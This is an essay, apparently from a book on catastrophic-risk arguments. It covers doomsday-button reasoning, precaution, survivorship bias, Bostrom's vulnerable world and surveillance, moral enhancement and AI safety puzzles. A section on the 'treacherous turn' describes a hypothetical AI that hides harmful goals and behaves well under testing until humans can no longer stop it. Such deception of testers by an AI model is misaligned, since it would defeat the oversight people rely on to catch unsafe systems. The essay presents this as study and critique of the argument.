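The objection does succeed against an author who treats fallibility alone as enough to rule an option out. Yampolskiy comes close to this when he says that there is no partial safety where humanity's existence is at stake. The present arrangements for nuclear weapons are only partly safe, and so is any plan to abolish them, because somebody might cheat. Requiring complete safety would therefore rule out every option and give no help in choosing between them.

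### Cars and doomsday buttons

Suppose a driver has a one in 10,000 chance per year of killing two people. The expected loss is 0.0002 deaths a year. Now suppose someone has a button that would kill all 8 billion people, and a one in a billion chance per year of pressing it. The expected loss is eight deaths a year, or 40,000 times the driver's. For the two losses to be equal, the chance of pressing the button would have to be one in 40 trillion per year. The defender can therefore let people drive and still object to the button, because no single crash is a catastrophe and so the *control premise* is false of cars.

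A fair comparison needs as many people with buttons as drivers. A billion such drivers would kill about 200,000 people a year, far more than the eight expected deaths from one button. But if a billion people each had a button, there would be a 63 per cent chance that somebody pressed one within the year. Cars also have benefits, for which most people accept a small risk of death, whereas a doomsday button has none. For something both dangerous and useful, such as a machine that makes DNA, the calculation has to include the benefits as well as the risk.

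The weak point in this reply is the figure of one in a billion. Insurers can estimate the chance of a crash from past crashes, but there is no such record for a doomsday button. If the true chance were one in 100 trillion, the expected loss would be 0.00008 deaths, which is less than the driver's. Anyone can produce a large expected loss by imagining a large enough disaster. A one in a billion chance that a toaster ends the world also comes to eight expected deaths. To avoid the conclusion that toasters should be banned, an author has to give some reason to think that the small chance is real.

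### When the remedy is also a risk

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) raises a related problem about precaution in general. He criticises the rule that regulators should act against a possible danger even without proof that it will do significant harm. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, contains a strong form of the rule that also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

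Sunstein objects that the strong rule gives no guidance, because every option carries risks. For example, a country that gives up nuclear power as a precaution may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. The rule forbids the coal too. Taken literally, it forbids strict regulation, inaction and everything in between.

Sunstein thinks the rule seems helpful only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind a loss more than they welcome an equal gain, they remember vivid dangers better than dull ones, and they tend to believe that nature is benign. He recommends that regulators take a "wide viewscreen" and consider all the effects of a decision together. A button story shows the listener only the button, and nothing that the remedy might damage.

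Comparing expected losses answers the charge of paralysis, because one risky option can be less risky than another. Suppose a safeguard would halve the eight expected deaths from the button but cause one expected death during installation. A rule against creating any risk would forbid both installing the safeguard and leaving it out. Comparing expected losses favours installing it, because that leaves five expected deaths instead of eight. Sunstein could accept this, since he grants that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of disaster, and gives preventing terrorist attacks as an example.

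The comparison is less helpful when people can't estimate the losses or disagree about what counts as a loss. For example, people don't agree on how many lives would have to be saved to make up for everyone on earth losing their privacy.

### Why we are still alive

One argument of this kind included a prediction whose deadline has passed. In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, a 1960 speech, the British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow argued that a dozen or more countries could acquire nuclear bombs in about six years. He called it a statistical truth that if enough countries made enough bombs, some would blow up "through accident, or folly, or madness". He expected this to happen within ten years at most unless countries agreed to restrict the weapons.

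What Snow predicted has not happened in 66 years. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, and no accident has caused a nuclear explosion. Snow's general claim could still be true, because even a tiny chance adds up to near certainty over enough bombs and enough years. But to predict an explosion within ten years, he needed some idea of how large the chance was, and he had no good evidence for that.

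Snow's defenders can also say that his condition was not met. The main nuclear powers signed a partial ban on testing in 1963 and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968. According to Bostrom, treaties are part of the reason only nine countries have nuclear weapons. On this account, the *exposure premise* turned out to be weaker than Snow feared, and warnings like his may have helped weaken it.

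The record since 1945 puts a limit on how dangerous the world can have been. Suppose that nuclear war has had the same average rate, *r*, in every year. The chance of getting through 81 years without one is

e^(−81*r*).

At a rate of 10 per cent a year, that chance would be about 0.03 per cent, so anyone who thinks the rate has been that high must believe we were extraordinarily lucky. The chance reaches 5 per cent when *r* is about 3.7 per cent a year, so we can rule out only rates above that with 95 per cent confidence. At a rate of 1 per cent, the chance of the world's actual record would be 44 per cent, and the chance of a nuclear war in the next century would be 63 per cent.

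The argument that we should already be dead therefore works against claims of a very high rate. It would work against Snow's forecast if the forecast had been unconditional, because a 95 per cent chance of an explosion within ten years corresponds to a rate of about 30 per cent a year. It doesn't work against the claim that nuclear war is unlikely in any one year but likely in the long run.

*Survivorship bias* can weaken even this evidence. The bias arises when failures remove themselves from the sample. For example, anyone who surveys living skydivers will find that none of them has died in a jump, however dangerous the sport is. For nuclear war, the size of the problem depends on how likely a war was to leave somebody to ask the question. Let *s* be that chance, and let *q* be the chance of 81 years without a war. Among the possible histories in which somebody is left to ask, the share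 with a clean record is

*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*s*).

Suppose that *q* is 5 per cent. If every war leaves survivors, the share is also 5 per cent. It rises to 5.5 per cent if nine wars in ten do, 34 per cent if one in ten does, and 100 per cent if none does, because then everybody who asks will find a clean record. The bias hardly matters for Snow's forecast, since a few bombs exploding would have left plenty of witnesses. It matters more for the kind of war Ellsberg describes, in which nearly everyone starves, and most for a doomsday machine.

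Even with a doomsday machine, the clean record may be some evidence that the danger was small all along, as it can be with the million people whose chance of pressing the button might be zero. Philosophers disagree about whether a whole civilization can reason this way about its own survival. They can avoid the dispute by studying near misses and smaller accidents, which people survive to report.

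### Dangers that nobody has discovered yet

A clean record also covers only the dangers people have had a chance to encounter. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) discusses the argument that there can't be an easy way to ruin the world, because somebody or something would have found it already. People have applied this argument to "ice-nine", a fictional form of ice that freezes any water it touches. They argue that if ordinary water could turn into ice-nine, it would have done so by chance long ago.

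Nielsen replies that even billions of years of chance would produce only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of water molecules. A scientist who understood water well could go straight to the dangerous ones. New weapons usually come from this kind of directed search.

Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and widespread magnesium sand, each grain protected by a thin coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Once the inhabitants learned enough chemistry to make some oxygen and a strong spark, one of them could start a fire that burned across the planet. Nielsen hasn't checked the chemistry in detail. If it is right, the inhabitants could have a perfect safety record for thousands of years and then cause a disaster with a single experiment.

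The opposite view is that we will never make such a discovery. Nielsen calls a version of it the *Friendly World Hypothesis*, which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even with today's limited policing and global governance. Anyone who believes this can reject the *control premise* for future technology as a whole. Nielsen used to assume the hypothesis was true, but now takes the vulnerable world seriously. He complains that many technology enthusiasts treat the friendly world as obvious and never argue for it. He also sees a range of positions between the two, because a discovery's danger depends partly on what else exists. For example, a new virus is less of a threat to people who are already immune.

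In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson responds to the claim that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, computers and so on. He says he has yet to see anyone produce data showing such a trend for any of these harms. He quotes a remark by the researcher Anders Sandberg that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles have similar lethality per dollar, and that heavier weapons need large support teams. Hanson's post is a fair challenge to anyone who says that the world is already becoming more vulnerable. The lack of a trend is weaker evidence about the future, because the inhabitants of the magnesium planet would also have had no trend to show.

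### Watching everybody

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Many people would see Bostrom's main remedy for drawing a black ball as a reason to reject his argument.

Bostrom considers several milder measures and finds that none works in general. Secrecy and restrictions on materials can fail, as they do in the easy nukes scenario, and threats of punishment don't deter people who are willing to die. He concludes that a general defence would need *preventive policing* good enough to stop nearly any individual or small group from doing something highly illegal. It would also need *global governance* strong enough to settle the most dangerous disputes between states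 and to deal with any state that refused to police its own citizens.

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive policing might look like. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, and its cameras and microphones send encrypted recordings to a computer, where software blurs intimate body parts. If the software detects suspicious activity, it passes the recording to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a police unit or a drone. If the system cost about 140 dollars per person per year, it could cover the world for less than 1 per cent of global income.

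Small chances of failure add up for this system as they do for the button. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or at least 8,000 people, would cause mass destruction and could not be deterred. If the system missed only one in 1,000 of them, about eight would get through. In the easy nukes scenario, this might mean the loss of eight cities, which civilization could survive. With a doomsday button, civilization would survive only if nobody got through, and the chance of that would be 0.03 per cent. Raising it to 99 per cent would require a system that missed no more than about one plotter in 800,000.

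False alarms would be a problem too. If the system accused one innocent person in 1,000, it would accuse 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for every real plotter. Bostrom suggests that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support locking up 100 innocent people for each real plotter. Even that ratio would require the system to accuse no more than one innocent person in 10,000.

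Bostrom argues that if the urn might contain a black ball, that is one reason to favour stronger policing and governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability of a black ball. Readers often take him to recommend these measures outright, but he offers "no judgment about the overall balance" and says almost nothing about the drawbacks because he considers them well known. He also asks only for the ability to suppress acts that nearly everyone opposes, not for wider control over people's lives.

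He stresses timing most. A laboratory could publish a result one week, and the next week a blogger could explain how to turn it into a weapon. A surveillance system would take years to build, so he suggests that states could develop one in advance and leave most of it unused. He admits that even an unused system would make oppression more likely.

Hanson objects to Bostrom's decision to leave out the drawbacks. He argues that scholars who look for unfamiliar benefits of stronger government in extreme future cases should also look for unfamiliar dangers. He also cites the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law". It is very hard to weigh unlikely disasters that would justify more government against unlikely ones that would justify less.

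Other critics say that surveillance is unnecessary because most dangerous inventions have antidotes. Cheap vaccines and good masks might defeat an engineered virus without anybody wearing a tag. They favour free and rapid research, which would shorten the wait for an antidote. But a vaccine has to reach nearly everyone to counter a virus that was released only once. If the vaccine took two years to distribute, those two years would be dangerous even if research had produced it on the same day as the virus.

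Bostrom proposes slowing research on dangerous technologies and speeding up research on protective ones, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks. His critics doubt that governments can tell which is which. His defenders reply to the point about antidotes that a black ball is defined as a technology that devastates civilization by default, so we have already assumed that masks and vaccines won't be enough. This is correct, but it makes the argument less informative, because the case for surveillance then applies only to technologies for which every other defence has failed, and nobody knows whether there are any.

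### The watchers as unreliable agents

All five premises of the button argument can also apply to a world government with a panopticon. Its leaders and officers could make mistakes or abuse their position, so the *agent premise* applies to them. They would have enough power to oppress or kill a large part of humanity, and Bostrom mentions that they might keep an arsenal of nuclear weapons in case a state tried to break away. No foreign country could intervene, and rebels could not plan in secret. Fewer people would be at the controls than with easy nukes, but the system might have to last for centuries. If it had a 1 per cent chance per decade of falling to a tyrant whom nobody could remove, it would have only about a 60 per cent chance of avoiding this for 500 years.

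Bostrom recognizes the danger, writing that a captured world government could be "game over for political progress". In his story, both software and people monitor the freedom officers, but then somebody has to monitor the monitors. Two-person rules and similar safeguards would help somewhat, as they do with nuclear weapons, though they work badly when everyone involved wants to keep the same government in power.

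Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, use the term *response risk* for the danger that a response to a risk does more harm than good. They point out that an authoritarian state could take over the surveillance that Bostrom describes. They also ask who gets to decide that this is a risk worth taking, since some people will welcome it and others will be appalled. They answer that the study of such risks should become more democratic, and that scholars should state their moral assumptions openly.

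Critics of world government add that states often have the power to solve problems but lack the will. Many governments knowingly subsidise harmful fuels and farming methods because small groups of voters or companies benefit. A government that feared losing power might also suppress harmless inventions that could strengthen its rivals, while looking for new weapons of its own.

A defender of surveillance can accept that the watchers are unreliable agents with a catastrophic control and still argue, on the *comparison premise*, that a black ball would be worse. But the comparison has to include milder remedies. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance this century that an easily made weapon will kill a billion people, for an expected loss of 10 million lives. Surveillance would prevent nine tenths of that loss, but has a 5 per cent chance of producing a tyranny that kills 100 million. On average,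 it would save 9 million lives and lose 5 million, a net gain of 4 million over doing nothing. Now suppose that background checks in laboratories and a few closely monitored DNA suppliers would prevent half the loss, with hardly any risk of tyranny. They would save 5 million lives on average, so they would be better than surveillance.

The example depends on invented figures, and Bostrom would reply that checks on laboratories protect only against some black balls. Nielsen looks for a way to avoid the choice. He is struck by how little harm Apple and Google seem to have done with the data they hold, given that Apple knows more about him than East Germany's secret police knew about most citizens. He proposes research into "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while giving strong guarantees of privacy and liberty. Past systems mostly served the people in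 charge and had little outside oversight, so he thinks designers have barely explored the alternatives. He doesn't yet have a design, and Apple's good safety record is open to the same doubts as any other.

### Making people better

Another remedy is to change the agents. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have argued for research into the kind of moral enhancement that Torres discusses, because technology has made it so easy to do great harm. This remedy is limited because kind people, like Torres's peaceniks, still make mistakes.

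Bostrom identifies another limit. Suppose that 10,000 people would use a dangerous technology to cause mass destruction, and that moral enhancement halves their number. This makes a difference only if 5,000 attackers are too few to devastate civilization but 10,000 are enough. We don't know how many it would take. Suppose the number could be anything from 1 to 10,000, with an equal chance for each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on). There are four such ranges, and the step from 5,000 to 10,000 covers about 0.3 of one, so the chance that halving the attackers saves civilization is

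0.3 / 4 ≈ 7.5 per cent.

This agrees with Bostrom's rough estimate that halving the number of such people would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. To protect against a single doomsday button, a programme would have to reach practically everybody.

Better motives would help more if only a few people or states had access. Two nuclear powers that felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do would have little reason to fear a first strike. Selecting staff carefully could also reduce the risk from a new technology in its first years, when only specialists in certain laboratories can use it. In these cases the defender of moral enhancement relies on a weak *exposure premise*, although the button stories are usually persuasive because they assume a strong one.

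A voluntary programme to improve people's character would probably miss those who needed it most. A compulsory one would give its organisers control over everyone else's character, and they would have to start before their own had been improved.

### Distrusting a good record

According to some arguments for caution about AI, good behaviour gives little reason for trust. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with harmful goals behaves well while it is weak, so that people will release it, and acts on its real goals once they can no longer stop it. On this view, an AI's friendly behaviour in a closed test environment doesn't show that it is safe. The argument supports the *agent premise* by explaining away the evidence against it.

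In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher compares this with a debate about God. Some philosophers argue that a good and all-powerful God would not allow pointless suffering, yet some suffering, such as that of a fawn dying alone in a forest fire, seems pointless. Sceptical theists reply that God may have reasons beyond human understanding, so the fact that suffering seems pointless to us doesn't show that it is. Their critics answer that this leads to moral paralysis. Someone who finds a child bleeding in the woods, they say, would not know whether to help, since the child's suffering might serve some greater good.

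Danaher thinks that distrusting an AI's good record may cause similar problems. If an AI can hide its abilities as well as its goals, a dangerous one might already exist. He asks whether Google's self-driving car, or IBM's quiz-playing system Watson, might be hiding its abilities until it has a chance to act on its goals. He compares this to David Hume's point that past sunrises don't prove that the sun will rise tomorrow, which people can understand but don't live by. Danaher limits the doubt to what people can infer about AI, whereas the sceptical theist's doubt might spread to all beliefs. Even this limited doubt would leave engineers unable to learn anything from testing.

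He draws two opposite conclusions and doesn't choose between them. One is that the idea of a treacherous turn leads to absurd beliefs, so Bostrom should abandon or revise it. The other is that the idea is correct and people should be even more worried than Bostrom is, enough to shut down all AI research.

An intermediate position is that a good record can be weak evidence without being worthless. Suppose we think there is a 10 per cent chance that an AI has harmful goals, and that a harmless one always passes our tests. If a harmful one would pass half the time, a pass should reduce our estimate to about 5 per cent. If it would pass 95 per cent of the time, our estimate should fall only to about 9.5 per cent. If it would always pass, our estimate should not change.

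How often a harmful system would pass depends on how well it can recognise the test, work out what the testers want to see, and keep up the act. An Atari can't do these things, and Danaher's self-driving car probably couldn't either. Defenders of the treacherous turn can therefore avoid the absurd conclusion by giving evidence that a particular system has these abilities. Engineers also have to ask whether their tests could detect such a system, much as the armed forces have to ask whether screening would detect a patient saboteur.

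### When a safeguard makes things worse

An argument for safeguards can even turn into an argument against them. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is 4 feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Giving her the chalk would be wrong, because it won't prevent the fall but will help her climb higher first, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones.

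Cappelen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI, using four premises. A serious failure is certain to happen at some point. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful. And we shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse. It follows that people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a highly implausible conclusion, but they think the argument is surprisingly hard to refute.

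The argument doesn't apply to every safety measure. It is no objection to sterilising surgical instruments, for example, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time. But it is a problem for anyone who uses a button story to argue that we need safeguards because catastrophe is certain sooner or later. If catastrophe is certain, a safeguard can only postpone it, perhaps until the weapons are more destructive.

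Cappelen and colleagues sort the possible replies by the step that each one rejects.

| Reply | What it denies | What it means for the climber |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism | Failure is certain | She may never fall |
| Mitigation | A later failure is worse | A net will soften the fall |
| Holism | The first failure is all that matters | One fall is only part of her career |

They argue against optimism on the grounds that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety takes much finer control than doing damage does. If a system's safeguards and dangers grew at the same pace, it would still have bad moments, and later ones would do more harm. They raise the same difficulties for mitigation, though they don't object to ordinary measures, such as developing a treatment for someone whom an AI is about to infect with a virus.

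The argument depends heavily on failure being certain and damage growing without limit. Suppose that the damage an AI could do doubles every year, and that a safeguard postpones the first failure from year 2 to year 10. A failure in year 10 would do 256 times as much damage as one in year 2, so the safeguard would be worth having only if it had a better than 99.6 per cent chance of preventing the failure altogether. But if the damage stops growing at four times its year 2 level, a chance of just over 75 per cent is enough. Optimists therefore don't need perfect safety unless the danger keeps growing without limit.

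The best reply may be the holist's, because a small early failure doesn't always prevent a large later one. Cappelen and colleagues themselves describe a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, when we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack 15 times as deadly, yet we should obviously do it, because 2,000 fewer people will die in total. They answer that AI may be different. The loss of the village might lead the town to post guards, and an AI industry that seems safe might attract more money and reach disaster sooner.

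Whether that answer works depends on how people respond to small disasters. If an early accident leads developers to stop or to build something much safer, preventing it could lead to deaths later. If they usually repair the fault and carry on, they are like a climber who falls from 4 feet and is back on the rock the next day, and refusing her the chalk does her very little good.
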